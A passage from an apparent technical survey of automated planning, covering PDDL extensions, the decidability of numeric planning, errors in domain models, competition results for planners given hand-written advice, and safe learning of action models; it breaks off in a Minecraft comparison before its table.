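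Probabilistic PDDL (PPDDL), from 2004, lets actions have random effects, so that loading a package might succeed nine times in ten. Sanner (2018), in *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, criticizes the typical PPDDL logistics domain for letting only one truck move at a time, and questions whether such a model would matter to a company like FedEx. To move several things at once, people have to write a separate action for each combination. Six elevators that can each go up, go down or stay still have 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Many independent chance events, such as a wildfire that may or may not spread to each part of a map, are also hard to describe in PPDDL.

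Sanner designed the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL) in 2010 for problems like these. An RDDL file gives a formula for the next value of each variable, instead of listing what each action changes. In the wildfire domain, a cell that still has fuel and isn't burning catches fire with probability

1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − n)),

where n is the number of burning neighbours, unless someone puts the fire out there. The probability is about 1% with no burning neighbours, 18% with three and 62% with five. RDDL also covers partial observability, which matters for a traffic controller that detects cars only at the stop lines.

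Sanner concedes that listing effects action by action is easier for the person writing the model. In RDDL, that person has to gather everything that can change a variable into one formula and state that the variable otherwise keeps its value, which STRIPS assumes automatically. But if many actions can happen at once, their effects may conflict, and Sanner leaves open how an effects-based version of RDDL would resolve those conflicts. His tutorial also lists timed processes as something still to add.

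*Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirement that a PDDL problem list every object in advance. In its hypothetical example, Bob wants a planner to decide how many trucks his new company should buy. Ordinary PDDL requires him to declare every truck he might buy, so he declares 1,000 to be safe. The planners take months, and the best plan uses 11. The paper adds the keywords `:new` and `:remove`, so that buying a truck creates it. In tests, a planner that supported the extension performed better with it than with the usual workarounds.

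With this extension, a planner can find a plan, if one exists, by trying all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on. If no plan exists, the planner may keep creating trucks for ever, and no algorithm can recognise every such case. Limiting the plan's length or the number of objects that exist at one time makes the problem decidable again.

Object creation also interferes with heuristics that ignore deletions. Corrêa proved that planning with object creation is undecidable even if actions never delete anything. A planner therefore has to simplify the problem further, for example by treating all the trucks that one action creates as interchangeable.

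*Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search* (2025) handles continuous parameters with control variables, which are numbers the planner chooses when it applies an action. For example, a refuelling action could let the planner decide how many litres to pump.

### Why numbers can make planning undecidable

Planning can become undecidable even without processes or new objects, because a number with no upper limit gives infinitely many states. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that numeric planning is undecidable even under severe restrictions. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) explains that the numbers can act as the memory of a simple computer while the true-or-false facts track the current instruction. Two numbers are enough to imitate any computer this way.

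In *Planning over Integers* (2023), Gnad, Helmert and colleagues reduced the requirements further, so that a condition may only compare one number with a constant and an action may only add a constant to a number or subtract a constant from it. These actions can still carry out rules like the one Lothar Collatz studied, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 5, the rule produces 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

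To apply the rule to 5, a plan subtracts 2 as often as possible and uses a second number to count the subtractions. Two subtractions leave 1, so the original number was odd. The plan then triples the remainder by adding 2, adds 6 for each subtraction, and adds 1, which gives 3 + 12 + 1 = 16. It repeats the procedure with 16, and its goal is to reach 1.

Conway had already proved that for some rule of this kind, no algorithm can determine for every starting number whether the sequence reaches 1, so no algorithm can solve every planning problem of this form. The construction needs only two numeric variables and a third variable, with a fixed set of possible values, that tracks the stage of the calculation.

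Helal and Lakemeyer later proved that planning with two numbers is decidable without that extra variable. Their algorithm handles infinitely many states at once by grouping them into arithmetic progressions, such as 3, 8, 13 and so on. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* identifies other decidable cases by restricting how the variables affect one another.

None of this affects the delivery problem. The truck can't refuel, so its fuel level only falls and can take only finitely many values. The number of values would stay finite even with a pump, provided it supplied fixed amounts to a tank of limited size. When a problem has no such limits, planners can still find many plans, but they may be unable to prove that no plan exists.

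### Three mistakes in the delivery model

Suppose now that PDDL can express everything that matters, but whoever wrote the file got a detail of the trucks or roads wrong. (A badly chosen goal is a separate problem, since even a perfect model can't correct it.)

The delivery file gives one fuel figure for each road, whether the truck is empty or loaded. Suppose a loaded truck burns 7 units from B to C instead of the listed 5. The planner produces the same four-step plan as before, and the plan passes validation because, according to the file, the truck leaves B with 6 units and needs 5. In reality, the truck runs out of fuel six-sevenths of the way to C. The delivery takes 4 + 7 = 11 units and the truck has 10, so no working plan exists.

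Changing the 5 to a 7 would make the file wrong for empty trucks. The model needs a second fuel figure for each road and a way to represent whether a truck is loaded.

The file also lacks a precondition in `load` to limit how many packages a truck can carry. This made no difference with one package. But suppose that two packages are waiting in B, both have to go to C, and the truck has room for one. The planner's solution is to load both and drive to C, which uses 9 units of fuel. A real truck would have to drive from B to C, back to B and to C again. Even at the original 5 units per trip, that takes 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 19 units.

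An overly strict precondition has the opposite effect. Suppose that a cautious author requires a truck to have 2 units more than a road needs:

```
(>= (fuel ?t) (+ (fuel-needed ?from ?to) 2))
```

The truck can still drive to B, where it has 6 units left. The road to C now requires 7, so a complete planner correctly reports that the model allows no plan. If the original figure of 5 is right, the truck could have made the delivery with one unit left. A validator doesn't help, because it would reject the plan that works. The planner would also give the same answer if the delivery really were impossible.

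### Why no list of preconditions is complete

Someone could add a capacity limit and separate fuel figures for loaded trucks. But the truck might also have a flat tyre, a flood might have closed the road, or the depot in B might have lost the package. However long the list of requirements becomes, anyone can think of another. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His paper *Circumscription* illustrates it with someone crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks have to be present and unbroken, and they have to fit each other.

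In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith divide the problem into three difficulties. The vocabulary may be unable to express some conditions, there may be too many conditions to write down, and checking them all before every action may take too much computation. They repeat another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because of a potato in the tailpipe, which few drivers would want to check for before every trip.

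McCarthy's solution, which he called circumscription, was to assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. A program can then conclude that the boat is usable, and withdraw that conclusion if given the fact that the boat leaks. PDDL's closed-world assumption is a cruder version of this, because it treats every unlisted fact as false. McCarthy acknowledged that such a conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Someone solving a puzzle can rely on circumscription, but McCarthy wrote that "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

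Others had suggested using probabilities instead. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of the strange possibilities, let alone estimate how likely they are. His example was a sea monster that swims up the river and swallows the boat. Probabilities help only with problems that someone has foreseen, such as a loading crane that fails one time in ten.

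Ginsberg and Smith tried to reduce how much people have to write. In their method, people state general constraints once, for example that two objects can't be in the same place. The program works out the result of an action and rejects the action if the result violates a constraint. This handles some awkward exceptions. For example, a block normally can't move to a place where another block stands, but it can if the two are joined, because the other block moves out of the way.

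Constraints alone don't determine whether an obstacle prevents an action or is removed by it. An engine can't run with a potato blocking its exhaust, but turning the key might either do nothing or blow the potato out. People still have to specify which constraints can block which actions. Ginsberg and Smith also leave aside obstacles that a system's vocabulary can't express, which are the ones its designers are least likely to have foreseen.

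### When replanning helps

Since nobody can foresee every obstacle, a system can instead monitor the plan as it runs. After each action, it compares the state it predicted with the state it observes, and if they differ, it makes a new plan from the observed state. This often works well. If a worker drops the package while loading it and nothing breaks, the package is still in B and the truck still has 6 units of fuel, so trying again takes only a little time.

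The missing capacity limit is also easy to notice, because the second package won't fit. But if the system then replans with the same model, the new plan will again begin by loading the second package. The system will keep trying until someone corrects `load` or the system learns from its failures. With a capacity limit in the model, it would find that the truck has enough fuel to deliver only one of the packages.

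The fuel error is harder to catch in time. The truck drives to B empty and burns the expected 4 units, so nothing seems wrong until it leaves with the package. A system that checks only at the end of each action won't notice the error until the truck fails to arrive. A driver who watches the gauge still has to react early. A seventh of the way to C, the truck has 5 units left instead of the predicted 5.3. If it turns round there, it gets back to B with 4 units, just enough to drive home to A without the package. Three-sevenths of the way to C, it has just enough fuel to get back to B, and after that it can't reach B or C with the package on board.

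Once the truck has stopped, replanning may be impossible, because the file can place a truck only in a city and this one is between two. As Ginsberg and Smith note about their own method, knowing that an obstacle blocks an action isn't enough to predict what will happen if the agent tries it anyway. That prediction usually requires a more detailed model. For the truck, the model would need at least positions along the road and some way to bring fuel to a stranded vehicle.

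Monitoring also depends on being able to observe the facts in the model. If nobody checks the label, the truck may carry the wrong package to C, and recognising the right package from a camera image is itself a difficult problem.

Monitoring can't reveal that the 2-unit reserve is too strict, because the planner finds no plan and the truck never leaves A. To find out, someone has to question the planner's answer or try the trip anyway. Yet designers often have good reasons to require a reserve. In Fox and Long's example, the safety threshold is meant to leave the lander enough power to survive until human operators can intervene. A reserve makes more failures recoverable, but it also rules out some plans that would have worked. In the delivery, the 2-unit reserve needlessly cancels the trip if the truck would burn 5 units, but saves the truck from getting stranded if it would burn 7.

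## What it costs to write and maintain a domain model

Someone who already knew about the errors in the delivery file could correct them in minutes, but finding them takes longer, and so does deciding what the file should contain. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) call this work "laborious and error-prone" in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, and many planning researchers would agree. Measurements of the work are less common than complaints about it, and they cover some stages much better than others.

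### From choosing the vocabulary to checking the result

Writing a domain model starts with choosing a vocabulary, and a deadline can affect that choice. In *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, Long and Fox (2011) describe preparing the problems for the 2002 competition, which they organised. They developed one domain, about satellites that observe targets, after discussions with NASA researchers. On a real mission, a target is visible only at certain times, a satellite can send data down only when it can reach a ground station, and engineers have to manage power and temperature. Long and Fox left all of this out, partly because they had limited time to encode the domain, write a problem generator and test the planners. They don't report how many hours this saved.

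The most direct figure for how long it takes to write a model comes from the team behind SHOP2, a planner that uses hand-written recipes to break large tasks into smaller ones. The team contributed a transport domain, UM-Translog-2, to the same competition. *SHOP2* (2011) reports that describing the domain in the planner's own notation was relatively straightforward, but working out how to describe it in PDDL took "several months". The team members were planning experts extending a transport domain from 1995, so much of the difficulty probably lay in the notation. They don't say how many people worked on the PDDL version, or for how many hours a week, so the total hours of work can't be calculated.

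In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) describe a small controlled experiment on debugging. They tested their editing tools on eight people who had never used PDDL but knew some Lisp, a programming language with similar brackets. The participants had access to a 30-minute video tutorial from the day before, and had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line domain file. They found 10.3 errors on average when the editor coloured correct PDDL and left mistakes white, and 7.6 when it didn't. Two people found all 17 with the colours, and nobody did without them. Two others found the colours confusing, and one of these found fewer errors with them than without.

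Even with the colours, the average participant missed almost 40% of the errors. The participants were beginners working against the clock, so their results are a poor guide to how professionals would do. But colouring mainly reveals the easier kind of error, such as a missing bracket or a misspelled keyword, and wouldn't reveal a wrong fuel figure.

Strobel and Kirsch also tested how quickly people could read a model. Participants typically took 33 seconds to answer a question about a domain's types with an automatically drawn diagram and 58 seconds without it. The diagram didn't show the actions, so a question that also required looking at them confused most participants. In another experiment, Hansson (2016) found that students understood domain models more easily when the models grouped basic actions into named procedures. Neither experiment timed anyone writing a domain model from scratch.

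Other tools try to prevent errors. *A Knowledge Engineering Tool for Modelling AI Planning Tasks* describes GIPO, which checks that the predicates and action schemas are consistent and that each problem matches its domain. It also describes itSIMPLE, which lets people draw a domain in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, and can check the result for deadlocks. But as Strobel and Kirsch point out, itSIMPLE doesn't carry changes in the PDDL file back to the diagrams. Anyone who fixes an error directly in the PDDL must also update the diagrams, or the two will no longer match.

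A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the world. SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, entered the 2000 planning competition with domain descriptions that its team had written by hand. Two of them contained mistakes that led SHOP to produce incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translates PDDL actions into the planner's notation, so people start from a correct description and add only advice on how to plan.

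The judges could recognise SHOP's mistakes because the official PDDL files defined what was correct. A delivery company has no such file for its own roads and trucks, so it has to check its model by asking its drivers or comparing the model's predictions with real trips. None of these studies measured how long that takes.

### Hand-written advice in the 2000 and 2002 competitions

People can also spend time writing search advice for a planner. The planning competitions of 2000 and 2002 were close to a natural experiment on how much this advice helps, because planners with hand-written advice competed beside fully automatic ones, which had only the PDDL files.

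One of the planners with advice was TALplanner, from Linköping University in Sweden. Its advice consists of rules that a plan must obey at every moment. Kvarnström and Magnusson (2011), in *TALplanner in the Third International Planning Competition*, give this rule for a domain about delivering packages:

[t] at(obj, loc) ∧ goal(at(obj, loc)) → [t+1] at(obj, loc)

One TALplanner rule requires that a package at its destination at time t still be there at time t+1. TALplanner abandons any partial plan that breaks this rule, so it doesn't spend time extending plans that pick up delivered packages.

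SHOP2's recipes instead specify what the planner should try. To transport a passenger by air, for example, the planner chooses a plane, brings it to the passenger if necessary, boards the passenger, flies to the destination and lets the passenger off. The recipe can also make SHOP2 consider the cheapest plane first. One version of this domain has five actions for planes and passengers. The SHOP2 team's description adds 13 recipes, five logical definitions and four bookkeeping operations, although some of these additions track time rather than guide the search.

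Fifteen teams took part in the AIPS 2000 planning competition, which allowed 30 minutes of computing time per problem, according to the competition's site. Bacchus (2000), the organiser, reports in *The Role of Logic in Planning* that TALplanner was "by far the fastest". He adds that comparing it directly with the automatic planners is unfair because people had given it extra knowledge. FF, which won among the automatic planners, had to work out its own guidance while solving each problem.

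The 2002 results are more detailed. The table shows the three planners with hand-written advice and the three automatic planners that solved the most problems:

| Planner | Hand-written advice | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | yes | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | yes | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | yes | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | no | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | no | 508 | 331 |
| FF | no | 284 | 237 |

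The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the teams chose which problems to attempt, and the planners with advice had 904 available, compared with 508 for the automatic planners. Most of the additional problems were larger. Long and Fox describe the large problems as beyond any automatic planner, but they also report that FF tried 76 of those meant for the planners with advice and solved 70.

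Long and Fox compared speeds on the smaller problems, which both groups had attempted. On problems without numbers or durations, TLPlan was about 2.6 times as fast as FF. On problems with durations, it was about 19 times as fast as LPG. This second figure exaggerates the benefit of advice because the LPG times come from a version set to look for better plans, which takes longer. Both comparisons leave out problems that only one of the planners solved.

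The advice didn't consistently produce better plans. For instance, LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's on problems with simple durations. But the advice helped a lot in one version of the satellite domain. Plans were scored on how much data the satellites collected, although the formal goals required almost nothing, such as a satellite pointing in a certain direction at the end. FF achieved the goals without collecting any data. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more data than the automatic planners because people had understood the scoring and written advice for it.

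Nobody knows how much work went into this advice. Long and Fox wanted to measure it, but "failed to find any way to usefully quantify this effort". They could have limited the time for writing advice, but the teams differed in size and experience, so equal time wouldn't have meant equal effort. They report that the teams had about two months to receive the problems and run their planners, and had to study the domains and test their rules in intense sessions. One competitor said the results would have been significantly worse with less time, and more time could have improved them. It is also impossible to tell how much of a planner's success came from the advice rather than the program.

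Some of this labour may be unnecessary. Bacchus argues that much of TALplanner's advice follows logically from the descriptions of the actions, so a program could work it out before planning begins. Long and Fox note that in several of the simpler domains, a heuristic like FF's seems to rule out everything the usual advice does, though they can't explain why TLPlan was still faster. Bacchus (2001), in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition*, also describes the automatic planners of 2000 as orders of magnitude faster than those of 1998. Such progress supports the argument that built-in knowledge loses in the long run.

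### Planning with an incomplete model

A planner can work without search advice but not without a model. Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, argues that researchers had concentrated on planning efficiently with ever richer models, while in many domains the first difficulty is getting any model at all. If modelling takes too much work, people won't use a planner, however fast it is. He proposes "model-lite" planning, which reduces the modelling work "possibly at the expense of reduced functionality". Yoon and Kambhampati, in *Towards Model-lite Planning*, add that a nearly complete model is faster and easier to supply than a complete one, and propose combining planning with learning.

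One way to plan with an incomplete model is to have its author mark the doubtful parts. Suppose that whoever writes the delivery file suspects that loading a package requires a forklift in the city, and that unloading may require one too, but can't find out. The two doubts give four possible versions of the domain. If no city has a forklift but the company can hire one anywhere, the planner has several options:

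| Plan | Steps | Versions in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| the original plan | 4 | 1 of 4 |
| hire a forklift in B | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| hire forklifts in B and C | 6 | 4 of 4 |

If all four versions are equally likely, the original plan has a 25% chance of working. The six-step plan is certain to work in this respect, but the company may pay for two forklifts it doesn't need. Each further doubt doubles the number of versions, so ten doubts give 1,024 versions.

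When a domain model is incomplete, a validator cannot always determine whether a plan is valid, and a complete planner cannot always determine whether one exists, because the answer may differ between versions of the domain.

The marks cover only the doubts the author had. If nobody thought of the trucks' limited capacity, a plan that overloads a truck would appear certain to succeed. The company saves labour at the start, but it has to handle more failures later or build a system that can learn from them.

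### Generating PDDL from engineering data

Some firms already have descriptions of their equipment that contain much of what a planner needs. Researchers have generated PDDL from several kinds of engineering model, including descriptions of manufacturing processes and diagrams of whole systems. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues, 2026) starts from capability models, which describe what each machine in a factory can do. These models are stored in the Asset Administration Shell, a standard format for digital descriptions of industrial equipment. The aim is to let production engineers use a planner without learning PDDL.

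A capability model describes each function of a machine by its input and output states. For a conveyor that moves a carrier to the next belt, the inputs include the carrier being on the first belt and the next belt being free. The outputs include the carrier being on the next belt and no longer on the first. Labels mark each state as a requirement or an assurance, and as "equal" or "not equal". A program turns requirements into preconditions and assurances into effects. A "not equal" requirement becomes a precondition that a fact be false, and a "not equal" assurance becomes an effect that deletes the fact.

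Nabizada and colleagues tried this on a model of a training production line with 30 conveyor segments, seven stations and four carriers. The program took nine files, one for each type of component, and generated a domain with 11 types, 11 predicates and nine actions, and a problem with 45 objects. This took about 0.3 seconds, and the planner accepted the result without manual editing.

They then compared four layouts to see whether two inner conveyor paths were worth having. With both paths, the shortest plan for making and shipping one product took 35 steps. It also took 35 steps with only the lower path, but 59 with only the upper path and 65 with neither. The product always travelled round the outer ring, and the lower path helped because idle carriers could use it to get out of the way. Engineers could easily have missed this effect. To test each layout, they changed only which conveyor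 segments were connected, and the program regenerated the PDDL. The four versions totalled about 520 lines.

The 0.3 seconds of computing time doesn't include the time Nabizada and colleagues spent making the nine source files by hand, which they don't report. A firm has to write or convert capability models unless it already has some with the right structure. The researchers suggest that language models might help with this. Even without that help, engineers can work with terms they know and reuse the files for other purposes.

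The method can't yet handle numbers or durations, so it couldn't represent the truck's fuel in the delivery domain. The researchers also didn't test the plans on a physical production line. An error in a capability model would carry over into the PDDL. If an engineer forgot to require that the next belt be free, the planner could send two carriers to the same place.

### Paying again when the domain changes

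The production line's layout was easy to change because the set of possible actions stayed the same. Adding a road to the delivery problem is also easy, since it takes only a few lines in the problem file. Limiting how many packages a truck can carry takes more work. Someone has to add numbers for the limit and the current load to the vocabulary, and change both `load` and `unload`. Every existing problem file then needs these numbers for each truck.

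Search advice can also become wrong when the domain changes. TALplanner's rule that delivered packages must stay where they are works well as long as packages don't get in each other's way. Suppose the company starts stacking them, and a package that has already arrived is on top of one that has to leave. The only plan may be to lift off the top package, take out the one below it and put the top one back. The rule would prevent the planner from finding this plan, even if the domain model were correct.

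Changes to PDDL can create work even when the domain stays the same. Kvarnström and Magnusson had to change TALplanner significantly to handle the new features in the 2002 competition. When Strobel and Kirsch reviewed the editor PDDL Studio in 2020, it could still read only PDDL 1.2, although the language had reached version 3.1.

Whether all this work is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. If it takes W hours to write, each of k changes takes U hours, and people use it to solve N problems, the average labour per problem is

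(W + kU) / N.

A hypothetical delivery model takes 300 hours to write and needs ten changes of 20 hours each, for a total of 500 hours. That is three minutes per delivery if the model is used for 10,000 deliveries, but ten hours per delivery if it is used for only 50, and a person could probably plan those 50 routes by hand in less time.

In the 2002 competition, most versions of a domain had about 20 smaller problems and 20 larger ones, so a team could use the advice it wrote for one version on about 40 problems. The PDDL version of UM-Translog-2 took several months of work and got much less use. The domain arrived late, and the planners produced so few results on it that Long and Fox left it out of their analysis. They still recommended it as a benchmark for automatic planners, which would spread that work over more problems.

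## Learning preconditions and effects from recorded actions

A company that already makes deliveries may not have to write its domain model by hand. If it has records of what its drivers did and what changed each time, a program can work out the preconditions and effects from them. These records are called traces, and the ones used here contain the starting state, then each action and the state that followed it.

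Many learning programs look for a domain model that is consistent with the traces, meaning that it could have produced them. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) point out in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that a consistent model can still be useless. For example, a model with all the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every recorded successful delivery, but it lets a planner unload packages from empty trucks.

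Some methods aim to learn a safe action model, which means that whenever the model allows an action in some state, the real world also allows it there and the result is the one the model predicts. Any plan that works in a safe model therefore works in reality. The idea goes back to Stern and Juba's *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), which was written with tasks in mind where a failure would have serious consequences or the agent can't replan. Their example is a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside someone's body.

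### Deleting preconditions and adding effects

Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, the algorithm by Juba and colleagues, needs to know the predicates and the parameters of each action. It works with literals, which are facts or their negations, such as "the truck is at B" or "the truck is not at B". For each action schema, it starts with no effects and with every literal about the action's parameters as a precondition. These include contradictory pairs, so at first the action is never possible. SAM then goes through the recorded uses of the action and makes two kinds of change:

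1. It deletes every precondition that was false just before the action. The action succeeded anyway, so it can't have needed that condition.
2. It adds an effect for every literal that was false before the action and true afterwards, since only the action could have changed it.

Juba and colleagues demonstrate this on a delivery domain with one truck, one package and cities A, B and C, but no fuel and no roads. They use three traces:

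- The truck and the package start in A. The truck drives to B and then to C without the package.
- The truck and the package start in A. The truck loads the package and drives to B.
- The truck starts in A and the package in B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it.

The action `move` has a truck and two cities, `from` and `to`, as parameters, which gives four literals: the truck is or isn't at `from`, and is or isn't at `to`. Before the first recorded trip, the truck was at A and not at B. SAM therefore deletes "not at `from`" and "at `to`" from the preconditions. After the trip the truck was at B and no longer at A, so SAM adds both changes as effects. Later trips change nothing. The other two actions also need only one recorded use each:

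| Action | Preconditions that remain | Effects added |
|---|---|---|
| move | truck at `from`, truck not at `to` | truck at `to`, truck not at `from` |
| load | truck at the city, package at the city, package not in the truck | package in the truck, package not at the city |
| unload | truck at the city, package in the truck, package not at the city | package at the city, package not in the truck |

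A hand-written file wouldn't include the negative preconditions, such as "truck not at `to`". SAM can't delete them because they were true every time. They do no harm here, because a truck can't be in two cities at once, and Juba and colleagues count the result as the real model. The third trace, which is the four-step delivery plan from the PDDL example, contains all three actions, so SAM could have learned this whole domain from that one recorded delivery.

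Stern and Juba's original method learns each grounded action separately. In one of their examples, it infers from a single delivery that driving from A to B requires the package to be in B, because the package happened to be there. SAM can't infer this precondition, since `move` has no package parameter. The original method also needs at least ten recorded actions in the small delivery domain, one for each grounded action, because it can't use a trip from A to B to learn about a trip from B to C.

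SAM learns only preconditions and effects that can be stated in terms of an action's own parameters. In the briefcase errand, carrying the briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. SAM can't learn this rule because those objects aren't parameters of the action.

SAM also assumes that each parameter of an action stands for a different object. Suppose one truck tows another, but a faulty record lists the same truck in both roles. If that truck then needs a service, SAM can't determine whether towing or being towed was the cause. An extended version of SAM handles such cases by splitting the action into several versions, each usable only where the outcome is certain. The number of versions can grow exponentially.

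### Why the result is safe, and what it rules out

For a recorded use of action a, let s be the state before it and s′ the state after it. SAM's result comes down to two formulas, taken over all recorded uses of a:

pre(a) = ⋂ s

eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ − s)

The preconditions are the literals that were true before every use, and the effects are the literals that became true in at least one.

The safety proof starts with the preconditions. A real precondition is true whenever the action succeeds, so SAM never deletes one. The learned action has all the real preconditions and perhaps some extra ones, so it can be executed in the real world whenever the learned model allows it.

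The effects SAM learns are all real, but it may miss some. Suppose driving off also shuts the truck's doors, and the doors were already shut before every recorded trip. The doors never change in the recordings, so SAM doesn't learn this effect. But it keeps "doors shut" as a precondition, because that was true before every trip. The learned model therefore allows a trip only when the doors are already shut, so the missing effect makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to every effect SAM can miss.

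But the model also rules out trips that would have worked, such as those that begin with the doors open. Similarly, if the vocabulary includes `road` and every road in the traces runs both ways, SAM will keep "there is a road back" as a precondition of `move`. The company won't notice until it needs to use a one-way street, when a complete planner may report that no plan exists. This is the same kind of error as the needless fuel reserve, and one recorded trip down a one-way street would correct it.

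The planner can't use an action that never appears in the traces. Stern and Juba note that no finite number of traces can guarantee learning the exact model. But Juba and colleagues prove that no safe model consistent with the same traces allows more plans than SAM's.

The proof assumes deterministic actions, complete and correct observations, and a vocabulary that can express the real preconditions. In the example without a `road` predicate, the learned `move` lets the truck drive straight from A to C. If no such road exists, the model is unsafe, and successful trips will never reveal the error. A single wrong observation can also remove a real precondition. If a truck sets off from A but the record places it elsewhere, SAM deletes "truck at `from`" and never restores it.

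### How many traces are enough

A safe model that rules out most deliveries is of little use. Juba and colleagues therefore estimate how many traces SAM needs, assuming that the traces come from the same mix of problems that the planner will face later. Let ε be the share of future problems that the learned model may fail to solve, and δ the probability of an unlucky set of traces that leaves the model worse than that. This number of traces is always enough:

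m ≥ (1/ε) × (2n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

Here n counts the ways of filling a predicate's parameters with an action's parameters. For the truck's location, `move` offers two ways, because it has two cities, and `load` and `unload` offer one each. The predicate for a package in a truck adds one way for `load` and one for `unload`, which makes six. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives

m ≥ 20 × (12 × 1.0986 + 2.9957) ≈ 323.6,

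so 324 traces are enough. This count, which is the one Juba and colleagues use, leaves out the package's location. Including it gives n = 8 and 412 traces.

The formula comes from counting possible models. Each of the six bindings can be required, forbidden or absent in the preconditions, and has three similar options in the effects, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models. If a model wrongly rules out an action in more than 5% of traces, the chance that none of 324 traces contradicts it is below 0.95³²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. Multiplying by 531,441 gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance that any such model goes undetected. The learned model is safe whichever traces are sampled, so these percentages concern only the plans it misses.

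The formula doesn't include the number of objects. For the delivery company with 10 trucks, 100 packages and 50 cities, adding `road` to the vocabulary increases n to 14 and the requirement to 676 traces. Stern and Juba's earlier bound depends on the number of grounded actions. This company has 102,000 of them, so that bound is about 2.2 billion traces.

In experiments, SAM needed far fewer traces than its bound. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from the planning competitions, using plans that a planner had found with the real model. SAM recovered the real model from one trace in eleven domains and from two in the other, a domain about parking cars. It never needed more recorded actions than FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, and often needed fewer. On the largest problem in a domain about robots painting floor tiles, for example, SAM needed 16 recorded actions and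 FAMA needed 52.

The bound is so much higher because it has to hold for any mix of problems, including one where an important action appears in only a few deliveries out of a hundred. A competition plan often uses the same few actions many times in different circumstances. The experimenters also knew the real model, so they could stop as soon as SAM had matched it, but a company without the real model can't tell when that has happened.

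### A strict model and a permissive one

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, offer a way to tell. They use version spaces, a technique from the early 1980s that tracks every hypothesis that fits the data by storing only the most cautious and the most permissive ones. The most cautious hypothesis is the model that SAM learns. The most permissive one starts with no preconditions and gains them when actions fail.

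Suppose the truck is in A, the package is in B, and someone tries to load the package in B and fails. Of the three preconditions in SAM's version of `load`, only "truck at the city" was false, so it must be a real precondition, and the permissive model adds it. Similarly, if loading in B fails with the truck in B and the package in A, the model adds "package at the city". If loading in B fails with both in A, either false condition could have caused the failure, so the permissive model allows loading if at least one of the two conditions holds.

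For effects, the strict model similarly includes only changes that the traces show, while the permissive model includes every outcome that the traces don't rule out.

A plan found with the strict model will work. If no plan exists even in the permissive model, the goal is unreachable. If a plan exists only in the permissive model, the traces are not enough to tell whether it will work, and the company can collect more traces or risk trying the plan.

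When the two extremes meet, the program has found the true model and can stop. It can also detect that one of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose the vocabulary lacks `road` and a driver fails to get from A to C, even though all of SAM's preconditions for `move` were true. Together, this failure and the earlier successes rule out every model in this vocabulary, which shows that the records contain errors or the vocabulary is missing something. SAM doesn't use failures, so it wouldn't detect the problem.

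Aineto and Scala tested both models on four competition domains, adding unnecessary parameters to the actions because the plans for two problems would otherwise have contained nearly everything there was to learn. The permissive model was generally more accurate at first and the strict one later, though this depended on the domain and on the number of failures in the data. In the blocks domain, where randomly chosen actions mostly failed, the strict model did better.

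### Fuel and other numbers

*Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) extended SAM to numeric quantities, such as the truck's fuel, with an algorithm called NSAM. It assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities, such as "fuel is at least the amount needed", and that effects are linear equations. It learns the effects by solving equations. For example, if trucks set out with 10, 7 and 5 units of fuel and arrive with 6, 3 and 1, NSAM learns that fuel falls by 4.

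For the preconditions, NSAM takes the convex hull of the recorded values, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In this example, the learned action is possible with any amount of fuel from 5 to 10 units. This is safe because a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them. But the learned preconditions can be much stricter than necessary. A truck with 4 units could make the trip, and one with 12 certainly could, but the learned model rules out both.

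Mordoch and colleagues show that NSAM's running time grows only polynomially with the number of observations, but that in the worst case it may need an impractical number of traces for some domains. In their experiments, it quickly learned models that solved most problems. *Enhancing Numeric-SAM for Learning with Few Observations* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) adapts it for cases with little data. The underlying difficulty is that successful actions give no explicit evidence of which conditions were necessary, as *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations* (Watted, Mordoch and Stern, 2026) explains. Aineto and Scala have since extended their pair of strict and permissive models to numeric domains, with guarantees for both at every stage of learning, in *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees* (2026).

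### Planning against imitation in Minecraft

Recorded actions can also train a policy directly, without any model. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in the video game Minecraft. One task was to craft a wooden sword, and a harder one was to craft a pogo stick, which requires wood, planks, sticks, a tree tap and a sack of rubber-like material. Crafting can't be undone, and each map has a fixed supply of wood, so a player who turns all the planks into sticks can never finish.

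In one approach, NSAM learned a domain model from expert traces and a standard planner, Metric-FF, used it to solve new problems. The main alternative was behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to choose the action that the expert would choose in each state. Three other methods without a planning model never learned either task. For the pogo stick, each method could train on 800 traces per map size. The table gives the share of new pogo-stick problems solved, for the shortest and longest expert solutions:

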